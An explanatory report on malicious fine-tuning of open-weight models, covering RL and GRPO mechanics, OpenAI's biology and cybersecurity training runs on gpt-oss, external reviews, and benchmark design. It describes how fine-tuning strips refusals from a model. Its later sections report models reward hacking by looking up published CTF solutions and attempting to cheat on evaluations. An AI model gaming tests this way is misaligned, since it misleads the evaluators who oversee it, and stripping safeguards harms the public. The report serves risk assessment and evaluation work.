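# Reinforcement learning for maximizing the biological and cyber performance of open-weight models

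## Worst-case testing of open-weight models and how reinforcement learning works

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, which are the numbers learned in training that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and train it further. Most people who do this want something like a better translator or a cheaper coding assistant, but some may want help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights therefore needs to estimate how much the model could help those people once they have trained it further.

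One way to get that estimate is for evaluators to train the model before an attacker does, making it as capable as they can in biology or computer security, and then test it. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss model in 2025 and called it malicious fine-tuning (MFT). MFT is an extreme form of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task, whether by prompting, tools or further training. Much of the training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task and the training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers.

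### Why testing the released version is not enough

Developers have often estimated the harm from an open-weight release by sending the model unsafe requests and reporting how often it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI paper on gpt-oss, object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker has no reason to leave unchanged. Models are trained to refuse, so more training can undo the refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Researchers have tried to build models that resist this, but when outside teams attacked the best of these defences, they held for only several hundred steps of adversarial training.

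Safeguards outside the model fare worse. A company that serves a closed model can use its own servers to screen what users type and what the model returns, watch accounts for patterns of abuse, and ban people. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without those servers and leave off any filter the developer ships with it. Casper and colleagues call these tools valuable to release but trivial to disable.

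The developer also cannot correct a mistake in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a motivated person will find a copy that someone else has stored.

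Tests of open-weight models should therefore measure what somebody could make of the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They recommend assessing an open-weight model by the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning, and treating it as crossing a danger threshold at a lower as-released score than a closed model would. They also explain that the strongest plausible attackers matter even if they are rare, because a professional team can strip the safeguards once and republish the result, and an ordinary user then only needs to know how to download a file.

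Wallace and colleagues assumed that the strongest plausible attacker would have machine-learning expertise, good RL infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of around seven figures in US dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. A score obtained under those assumptions is weak evidence of what a lone hobbyist could do. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises evaluators for routinely leaving such assumptions implicit and proposes that they write them down before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial. The written assumptions would cover the attacker's technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

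It is safer to read the result of even a well-specified worst-case test as a higher and more realistic lower bound on worst-case behaviour than as an upper bound. A training run shows that the model can reach at least a certain score, but another team with better data might go further. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this when they list ways they may have fallen short, including small training sets and simple tools. Tse and colleagues describe ordinary tests as giving a lower bound and tests on modified models as giving "tighter upper bounds", but the second description seems too generous.

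A developer might still justify releasing a model that scores high on these tests by arguing from marginal risk. If another downloadable model already does as well, publishing one more adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues accept this reasoning but warn that small increases in risk across many releases can add up to a large one. Despite agreement that such tests matter, few developers had published any by early 2026. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with reported pre-release tests of adversarially fine-tuned versions.

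### What the two kinds of training optimise

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y gives p(y | x), the probability that the model produces y in response to prompt x. Both kinds of training change these probabilities by changing the model's weights.

In SFT the trainer has a file of prompts paired with good answers, and adjusts the weights to minimise

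average of −log p(y | x), over the pairs (x, y) in the file.

The quantity −log p is large when the model thinks the example answer unlikely and zero when it is certain of it, so making the average smaller means making the examples more probable. In RL the file contains only prompts. The model writes the answers, some procedure gives each a reward r(x, y), and the trainer adjusts the weights to maximise

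average of r(x, y), over prompts x from the file and answers y that the model itself produces.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that the two methods are closely related. An SFT update adjusts the weights to make a stored answer more probable, and every stored answer counts equally. An RL update does the same for an answer the model generated itself, but multiplies the update by the reward that answer earned. With rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the simplest RL amounts to training the model on its own correct answers.

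To use SFT, an evaluator must already have good answers, which in a specialist field means paying experts or copying from a stronger model, while RL needs only tasks and a way to score them. Training on examples can also arguably hold a model back. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that people who write example answers tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them, so a model that imitates the answers never practises those steps. However, RL can only reinforce something the model already does at least occasionally.

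### One step of group relative policy optimization

The most widely used RL algorithm for this kind of work is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO works on groups of rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, including the model's reasoning, any commands or searches it issues, and their results.

Suppose the task is a programming puzzle and the group size is 16. The current model attempts the puzzle 16 times, with some randomness, so that the attempts differ. A checker awards 1 to each attempt that solves it and 0 to the rest. Say two succeed. The mean reward is 2/16 = 0.125, and the trainer subtracts it from every reward to get what RL researchers call the advantage:

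- each of the 2 successes gets 1 − 0.125 = +0.875
- each of the 14 failures gets 0 − 0.125 = −0.125

The update then makes the tokens of each successful rollout more likely and those of each failed rollout less likely, in proportion to these advantages. The advantages sum to zero (2 × 0.875 = 14 × 0.125 = 1.75), and each success counts for seven times as much as each failure. Later, when the model solves the puzzle 12 times in 16, the mean is 0.75, so a success has an advantage of only +0.25 and a failure has one of −0.75. Each failure then counts for three times as much as each success.

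Subtracting the group's mean reward corrects for difficulty, so a reward of 1 counts for little on a puzzle that the model nearly always solves. The mean serves as an estimate of the expected reward. Before GRPO, the usual method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), got this estimate from a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, which had to predict the final score from a partial answer. DeepSeek's researchers found that the second network used a lot of memory, and they argue that predicting the final score is nearly impossible when the model may later revise the beginning of a long answer. GRPO also limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in any one update, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

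The example leaves out one step of Shao and colleagues' original method, which also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The standard deviation in the example is about 0.33, so the division turns +0.875 into roughly +2.6. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) showed that this step biases training by difficulty, because rewards vary little on very hard and very easy tasks, so their advantages are scaled up the most. The division raises the advantage of a success from +0.94 to about +3.9 on a task the model solves once in 16 tries, but only from +0.5 to about +1 on a task it solves 8 times in 16. In dangerous-capability testing, the tasks of most interest are those the model hardly ever solves, so the choice determines how strongly training reinforces what may have been a lucky guess. The example follows Liu and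 colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO, which drops the division.

The usual form of GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a model runs forty sensible commands in a security exercise and then fails because of the forty-first, the update makes all forty-one less likely. Training favors useful habits over harmful ones only across many rollouts, because the useful ones appear more often in the rollouts that succeed.

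### When every attempt fails

Now let all 16 attempts fail. Every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. Apart from the pull towards the reference copy, the weights do not move. The group has used as much computing as any other and taught the model nothing. (A group in which all 16 succeed is just as empty, since every advantage is 1 − 1.)

The share of groups that contain a success depends on the solve rate. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, the chance that 16 independent attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power 16, or about 85%, so only about 15% of groups contain a success. At a solve rate of 10% the figure is 81%, and at 0.1% it is under 2%. With 64 attempts per group, 47% of groups at the 1% rate contain a success, but each group takes four times as much compute, and training still needs a hundred attempts per success on average. This is tolerable when an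 attempt is a two-line sum, but when it is an hour of work on a simulated network, it may be the largest cost in the project.

Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem. One common response, dynamic sampling, is to keep drawing groups and discard the uninformative ones. *State2State* (2026), a study of agent training, samples until it has enough groups with mixed results or a fixed budget runs out. Dynamic sampling makes each update less noisy, but it cannot produce successes on tasks the model never solves.

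Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested that harder situation on a graph-search puzzle that their starting model never solved. They tried recent methods that give denser rewards, encourage varied attempts or assign credit more finely, but the model didn't start learning with any of them. When they added easier puzzles to the training set without changing the algorithm, the model learned on those and eventually solved the hard ones. This was a single toy task, but the mechanism is general enough that the result probably carries over to other tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, also recommends choosing learnable tasks and giving partial credit.

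If an evaluator trains a model on difficult security exercises for a worst-case test and the score stays flat, the model may have reached its ceiling. Or the exercises may have been so hard at the start that almost every group of attempts had no successes, which left the model little to learn from. In that case, an attacker whose exercises had a better range of difficulty could have improved the model further. A reader cannot tell which explanation is right without the solve rates from the start of training.

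### Rewards from a program and rewards from a rubric

A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes by checking the outcome. For example, if a model is asked to write a function that returns the day of the week for any date, the checker can run the function on 200 dates whose weekdays are known and award 1 if every answer matches and 0 otherwise. Security training can use existing capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the player recovers a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. The checker only has to compare two strings. Such rewards are consistent and easy to compute, but they don't measure how the model reached the outcome. A model that finds the flag in a published solution earns the same 1 as a model that broke into the system. Earning a high score in a way that does not accomplish what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking.

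Many biology questions can't be graded by comparing the answer to a reference string. A rubric reward handles these with a weighted list of criteria, and a grader, usually another language model, judges whether the answer meets each one. For the question of why bread dough rises, the rubric might give three points for saying that yeast produces carbon dioxide, two for saying that gluten traps the gas, and one for mentioning that warmth speeds it up. An answer that covers only the first two earns five points out of six. Wallace and colleagues used this kind of grading to score long biology answers. Partial credit eases the sparse-reward problem, since 16 long answers will rarely all score the same. But it makes inconsistent grading a problem, because GRPO responds to any score difference within the group, including those the grader introduces, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies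 these differences when the answers are otherwise nearly equal.

### Success over several attempts

An attacker may not need a model that works every time. Evaluators therefore report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Make n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the c successes. Then

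pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-sized selections that contain only failures. For the earlier puzzle, with 2 successes in 16, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 77%. A shortcut that treats 12.5% as the true solve rate and computes 1 − 0.875⁸ gives only 66%. Chen and colleagues warn that the shortcut consistently underestimates.

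The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed, can reverse a comparison. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with three tasks. One solver has success rates of 0.1%, 70% and 90% on them, and the other has 5%, 10% and 25%. On a single attempt, the first solver leads by 53% to 13% on average. With twenty attempts, the second leads by about 84% to 67%, because it has a good chance of solving each task, while the first solver almost never solves the first task. Which figure matters depends on the attacker. Wallace and colleagues observe that someone privately searching open-source code for flaws can retry until the money runs out, whereas hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably reveal the intruder.

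Shao and colleagues found that RL raised their mathematics model's accuracy when they took a majority vote over several answers, but did not raise its pass@k. They concluded that RL had made correct answers more frequent without adding to the set of problems the model could solve. They tested one 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of mathematics problems, so the result may not hold for longer tasks or later methods. If the same holds in security or biology, RL mainly reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs, which matters much more to someone who gets one chance than to someone who can check answers and try again.

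### Willingness, tools and skill

A model's score can rise after malicious fine-tuning because it stopped refusing, because it gained a tool such as a web browser or a command line, or because the training made it better at the subject. A fair test has to separate these causes, since they make different amounts of capability available to different people.

Removing a model's refusals can raise its score so much that it hides the effects of other changes. On one set of long biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer. Comparing that zero with a trained model's score would credit the training with everything the model already knew. Wallace and colleagues therefore made a version that almost never refused but kept its general ability, and reported its results separately. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers' report on a Swiss open model, describes a similar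 precaution. For risks that involve malicious users, the developers test versions with the refusals removed alongside the release candidates. Neither step alone measures what domain training adds. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their biology model's improvement to the end of refusals and the browsing tool.

A hypothetical example shows how a test can separate the effects of removing refusals, adding a browser, and training with RL. On a 100-question biology exam, the released model scores 5. A version that no longer refuses scores 45, and the same version with a web browser scores 60. After RL on biology tasks, still with the browser, it scores 63. Saying "training raised the score from 5 to 63" would be true but badly misleading, because 40 of the 58 added points come from willingness to answer and 15 from the browser. Once one person has published an unrestricted copy, anyone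 can get those 55 points. Only the last 3 require the expertise and computing power of a serious RL effort, and with 100 questions a difference of 3 could easily be chance.

The comparison is valid only if every version gets the same number of attempts at the same held-out questions (questions that did not appear in training). RL with a browser may teach a model to search better without teaching it any biology, so the evaluator should also test the trained model without the browser. If it scores 45 again, the extra 3 points, assuming they are real, came from better searching.

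## OpenAI's biology training run on gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to do as well as possible on biology tests. It wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to the level called High in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the biology-trained model fell short of High. OpenAI then published the weights of the ordinary version and did not release the biology-trained one.

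### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had a seven-figure computing budget but could not build gpt-oss from scratch. Such an attacker would mainly lack the expertise, and the computing for all the experiments that come before a successful training run. The successful run itself would cost about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training of gpt-oss-120b at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and the estimate assumes a rental price of two dollars an hour.

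Someone with more resources could still make the model more dangerous without meaning to. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and reviewed the study's methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that version and avoid most of the cost. METR notes that this case fell outside the threat model and that OpenAI did not ask it to assess such cases.

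The assumed attacker is also far more capable than the novice in the definition of High. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice has, and they use the result to help estimate an upper bound on what novices could gain. That is fair as long as novices can't get the expertise elsewhere. Fine-tuning a biological model used to take time, skill and experience in computational biology, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI coding assistants now supply part of that.

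### Training with a web browser

The team used incremental RL, giving a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b more reinforcement learning. They used the same training software as for OpenAI's own reasoning models and ran the model at its highest reasoning effort. OpenAI says it chose RL because its software can add new capabilities without disturbing the way the model reasons. The researchers did not report a supervised run on the same biology material, so the study cannot show that RL was the better choice. They expected only targeted gains, because gpt-oss had already had extensive RL on a broad range of tasks.

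During training, the model could use a web browser at any point in its reasoning. The released gpt-oss could already browse, but the team tried to improve this skill because earlier work at OpenAI had found that browsing raised biology scores substantially. It reused the browsing tasks from the training of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes up what it finds.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on biology questions from public sets and from sets it had built itself, some of them with outside experts. It also had o3, then its strongest reasoning model, insert errors into ordinary laboratory protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. In early experiments, the model had lagged furthest behind human experts at debugging protocols. METR had also urged OpenAI to train on material closer to the protocol test.

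Some of this training data came from the same sources as the tests. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped OpenAI create one of the training sets and two of the tests, and one of the public training sets belongs to the same collection as the protocol test. This overlap is acceptable in a worst-case study, since an attacker would also train on whatever looked most relevant. But a high score may partly reflect familiarity with a style of question, and a low score after such training is more informative.

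### What OpenAI disclosed about the reward

Wallace and colleagues name the tools and the sources of questions they used for the biology tasks, but they don't describe how they rewarded the model's answers. The only reward they describe is the one for the stage that stopped the model from refusing, and they do so only in general terms.

Some of the grading method can be guessed from the tasks. A program can check a multiple-choice answer, and a grader can compare the model's diagnosis of a planted error with the error's known location. Open-ended tasks such as brainstorming would need a grading model to judge the answers, with a rubric or in some other way, but Wallace and colleagues do not say whether they used one. They also do not say how they weighted the different kinds of task, how many attempts the model made at each question, or how much of the seven-figure budget the run used.

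OpenAI deliberately withheld details of the training run to avoid giving attackers a recipe. That seems right, but it limits what outsiders can conclude. For instance, the paper doesn't give starting solve rates for the planted-error exercises, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model's later weakness at debugging was a real limit on its ability or came from exercises that were too hard to learn from.

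The missing information about graders matters for the long-form questions because a language model also graded that test. OpenAI compared the grader's judgements with a biosecurity expert's and adjusted both the rubric and the grader in response. However, a grader that agrees with an expert on ordinary answers may be fooled more easily by a model trained against a similar grader. There is no sign that this happened, but readers can't rule it out without knowing what the training reward was.

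### Scores against human experts

OpenAI reports most of the scores only as bars in charts, so they are clearest when compared with the human baselines and the other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Trained gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Explain how to fix an error in a published protocol | 54% | Below | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
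| TroubleshootingBench | The same, with protocols that are not online | 36.4% | Below | Ahead by a statistically significant margin |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on hands-on know-how | 80% | Below | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Long-form questions | Written answers about biological threats, scored with a rubric | About 20% | Above | Level with all three, within noise |

The model did best at recalling, finding and organising written information, and worst at working out why an experiment had failed. This is clearest on ProtocolQA, where each of the 108 questions describes a protocol containing a serious error and the result of following it, and asks for the correction. Nineteen scientists with PhDs supplied the human scores. The 54% figure is the 80th percentile of these experts according to Wallace and colleagues, but their consensus score according to the model card. The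 discrepancy matters little here, because OpenAI reports that every model it tested also scored below the median expert's 42%.

Because the ProtocolQA protocols are public, a model might have seen the correct versions in training or could look them up. OpenAI blocked the relevant websites, ran a classifier over the browsing records to flag cheating, and had people review whatever it flagged. It also built TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote down procedures from their own laboratories that were not available online. The final set has 52 protocols with three questions each. Twelve experts answered one question per protocol, and the models were tested on the same 52 questions. The 80th percentile expert got 36.4%, or about 19 questions right, so a model can fall below the baseline and still be of some use. With only 52 questions, a score near that level has a 95% margin of error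 of roughly 13 points in either direction.

The tacit knowledge test covers things that people usually learn by trying a procedure or by knowing others in the field. Every model beat the 80th percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none reached the 80% baseline obtained by taking the experts' most popular answer to each question.

OpenAI also tried voting with the model. Several copies answered each question independently, and OpenAI took the most common answer, but the score did not rise however many copies voted. Voting probably helps the experts because they make different mistakes, so those who are right can outvote those who are wrong. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and voting cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. For this test, at least, an attacker would gain nothing by using more computing power to generate repeated answers.

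The trained model scored above the expert baseline on the long-form questions, but the other open-weight models did about as well. It scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other three tests. Even the one-point lead is doubtful, because OpenAI's model card, which used the final release of gpt-oss instead of the near-final version, shows o3 ahead on that test too.

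### SecureBio's external tests

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested the trained model on four more question sets, which covered work with particular pathogens, general molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and specialist knowledge that only a few experts in the world have. On average across the four sets, the trained gpt-oss roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

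That lead is narrow for tests of this size. The virology set had 101 questions after OpenAI dropped those that needed images, so a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The specialist set had only 70 questions. Averaging over four tests reduces the noise, but there was also some doubt about how well the browsing software worked for DeepSeek's model.

The match with o3 is also limited to these question sets. SecureBio's full assessment included longer design tasks, agent exercises and manual probing by its staff. OpenAI reports that, over the whole assessment, SecureBio placed the trained gpt-oss above R1-0528 but below o3 in reliability and depth. The full assessment seems the better guide to what an attacker would get, since a person planning something difficult needs help that stays reliable over many steps.

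### Where the improvement came from

Wallace and colleagues credit most of the biology improvement to the end of refusals and the browsing tool when they explain why their cybersecurity run achieved so little. But in presenting the biology results, they attribute the improvement partly to the end of refusals and partly to increased biological capability, which allows more of the improvement to come from skill the model acquired through RL.

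The released model refused often on only one of OpenAI's four tests, the long-form questions. Most of the trained model's rise from zero on that test could have come from answering instead of refusing, since rival models without the biology training scored about the same once OpenAI had worked around their refusals. The released model seldom refused on the other three tests, so any improvement on them must have had another cause.

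The effect of browsing is harder to isolate. An attacker can give the model a browser without any RL, but greater skill at using it comes from RL. Separating that skill from knowledge of biology would require testing the trained model without the browser, and Wallace and colleagues do not discuss such a test.

The remaining evidence that the model gained biological skill is weak. On TroubleshootingBench, where the web is least likely to contain the answer, the trained model beat the other open-weight models by a significant margin, but so did gpt-oss before the extra training. On ProtocolQA, the model scored below the median expert even though the team had trained it on exercises that closely resembled the test. RL may well have taught the model some biology, but the published comparisons don't show that this accounts for more than a small part of the gain.

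One possible reason is that these tasks depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. RL makes a model better at using what it knows or can look up, but it is a slow way to teach facts. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by training the model on biological text, including the kinds of documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. OpenAI had also cut several other biology datasets to about half their size. To test whether this mattered, the team gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose data had not been cut this way, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology. They suggest that adding biology text may therefore not give attackers a quick improvement. I would not put much weight on this comparison, because the two models differ in other ways and the result concerns the halved datasets more than the hazardous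 documents.

Work on genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, suggests that training on additional data can restore capabilities that filtering removed. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Evo 2 on a type of data that its developers had left out, which by GovAI's account partly recovered the missing capability. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a test framework, BioRiskEval, whose results also suggest that harmful knowledge can persist in a filtered model and that fine-tuning and other common techniques can recover it. These models are very different from gpt-oss, but the results are a reason not to treat an RL run as a full test of what an attacker could do.

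### Rivals without the same training

OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools. On the long-form questions, for example, only its own models had a browser, not the three rivals. Wallace and colleagues partly made up for this by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

The unequal treatment strengthens the paper's claim that gpt-oss added little risk, since gpt-oss had most of the advantages and still scored only about the same as the other models or slightly higher on most tests. It also means the study understates how dangerous the open-weight models of 2025 could have become. If an untrained Kimi K2 matched the trained gpt-oss on tacit knowledge, a trained Kimi K2 with a browser might have beaten it.

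The claim also depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, which gpt-oss beat in SecureBio's tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI cites their scores as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. In the ICLR 2026 abstract, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. This judgement about marginal risk would have been harder to defend a few months earlier.

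### METR's review

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. METR worked from an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI restricted recommendations to changes it could make within 14 business days.

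METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. In response to some of the recommendations, OpenAI added the planted-error exercises, corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and reran all the models on the corrected version.

According to METR, OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine of the 17, but the entries in METR's table add up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, one of three requests for information, and none on mitigation. The difference most likely comes from a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR calls partially addressed and leaves out of the total.

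That item was also the most serious disagreement. o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's classification could plausibly depend on its ProtocolQA score. METR asked which baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and when METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them. Outsiders can therefore check that the trained model scored below several expert baselines, but not that it stayed below OpenAI's thresholds.

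METR wrote its review under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the text. METR states that this did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. The reference concerned the same request for clear criteria.

### Later open-weight models

No developer appears to have published a comparable worst-case training study, in biology or cybersecurity, of an open-weight language model released in 2026. Tse and colleagues recommend such tests. They describe how vetted security partners evaluated the recent model GLM-5.3 before its weights became public, but they mention no adversarial training.

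The published tests measure other things. The British and American government institutes for AI testing examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before its planned open-weight release (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They found that it scored 32% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model, and completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. They describe no fine-tuning, so these scores show what the model could do as supplied. In biology, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares which requests 52 open and closed models refuse.

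*A Few Steps Further* (2026) also studies "malicious finetuning", but uses the term differently. Its attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability, and does not aim to make the model better at biology.

In 2025, OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss relied on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High and which the trained gpt-oss did not surpass overall. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three models in its new family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026), so none of them could serve as a reference point in the way o3 did. For a stronger open-weight model, a developer would have to compare the trained version with the danger threshold itself, and OpenAI has not published the threshold it uses for biology.

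## OpenAI's cybersecurity training run on gpt-oss

OpenAI trained a second copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible at hacking, under the same assumptions about the attacker as in the biology run. The training made little difference. The trained model did slightly better than the original on professional-level CTFs, though the difference could be due to chance, and it could not break into any of five simulated networks without help. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that this model also did not reach the High capability threshold.

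Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm in cybersecurity to come from skilled attackers who use AI to scale up their operations, so they tested whether gpt-oss could carry out an attack by itself. They compared it only with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be well below High in this domain, and tested no other open-weight models. The results can therefore support the claim that gpt-oss was not very dangerous in absolute terms, but not that it added little to what people could already download.

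### How a CTF produces a reward

Suppose the organiser of a beginners' cryptography challenge writes a short message containing the string flag{blue-heron-42}, replaces each letter with the one seven places later in the alphabet, and gives the player the scrambled text. The player tries the 25 possible shifts until one produces readable English, then submits the flag. A program compares the submission with the stored string and awards 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

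OpenAI's challenges were harder, but a program can check the answers in the same way. In some, the flag is on a machine running vulnerable software. In others, the player must analyse a program to find a weakness, or find the inputs that make a running program reveal the flag. Wallace and colleagues don't specify the training reward, but comparing the submitted flag with the correct one is the obvious choice.

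*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes rewards of this kind as less prone to reward hacking than reward models learned from people's preferences. A flag is an especially good check because a player who hasn't reached it has almost no chance of guessing it. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman looked for cheating in test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess a flag at least once, and no guess succeeded.

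Checking for a side effect is less reliable than checking for a flag. In another of CAISI's tests, models had to exploit a particular software flaw, and the grader checked for a result such as an unresponsive server. Several models got credit for causing the result without using the flaw. A flag check avoids that problem, but it cannot show where the model found the flag.

### The training challenges and the tests

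A security expert at OpenAI sorted public capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional levels, while others stayed uncategorized. The team trained gpt-oss on the 264 high-school, collegiate and uncategorized challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test. Every collegiate and professional challenge required the player to chain at least two steps, so that copying a textbook example would not work.

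In each rollout, the model worked in an isolated Linux environment with common security-testing tools. It reasoned, issued a command, read the result and reasoned again. It could also use a web browser.

A model that trains for too long on 264 tasks may start to memorise them, so that its score on those tasks keeps rising while it gets worse at others. The team therefore decided when to stop training by tracking the model's score on Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level challenges, after removing a few that overlapped with their other sets. Because they used Cybench to pick the stopping point, the finished model's score on it would overstate the model's ability, so they needed a separate professional set. Cybench is also only a rough guide to when to stop, since with fewer than 40 challenges left, solving one more raises the score by over 2.5 points.

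The five simulated networks, which security researchers call cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out a longer attack from start to finish. OpenAI rated four of them easy and one medium. The medium one was an online shop in which the model had to move between several machines and exploit several weaknesses. On each network, OpenAI tested the model with three levels of help, giving it the goal alone, a rough plan, or part of the code for a solution.

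Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, but they expected a security professional could solve all five networks and most of the CTFs. They treated a low score as strong evidence that a model lacked skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own, but a high score would not have been enough to classify a model as High.

### Keeping published solutions away from the model

After a CTF competition, players and organisers often post walkthroughs online, and some include the flag. A model that finds one of these during a test gains a point it did not earn. Finding one during RL is worse, because training reinforces what the model did. Suppose one of 16 attempts at a hard challenge finds a walkthrough with the flag and the other 15 fail without cheating. The original form of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, gives the attempt that cheated an advantage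 of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26, so the model learns to look for walkthroughs. Wallace and colleagues do not name their RL algorithm, but any method that reinforces high-scoring attempts has this problem.

To keep the model from looking up solutions, OpenAI had o3 search the web for every domain with a walkthrough or the source code of a challenge, repeated the search until the list seemed complete, and blocked those domains. It also blocked any page that contained a challenge's flag or name, except for a few challenges named after ordinary security terms. OpenAI reports never seeing the model cheat with its browser.

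Later evidence suggests that they were right to worry. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge using a solution from the internet, and one in which o3 did. It estimates that at least 0.3% of Cybench logs contain such a success. Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its flag-finding tasks, for instance by searching for solutions online. The Decoder reported that the rates ranged from 7.8% of task attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

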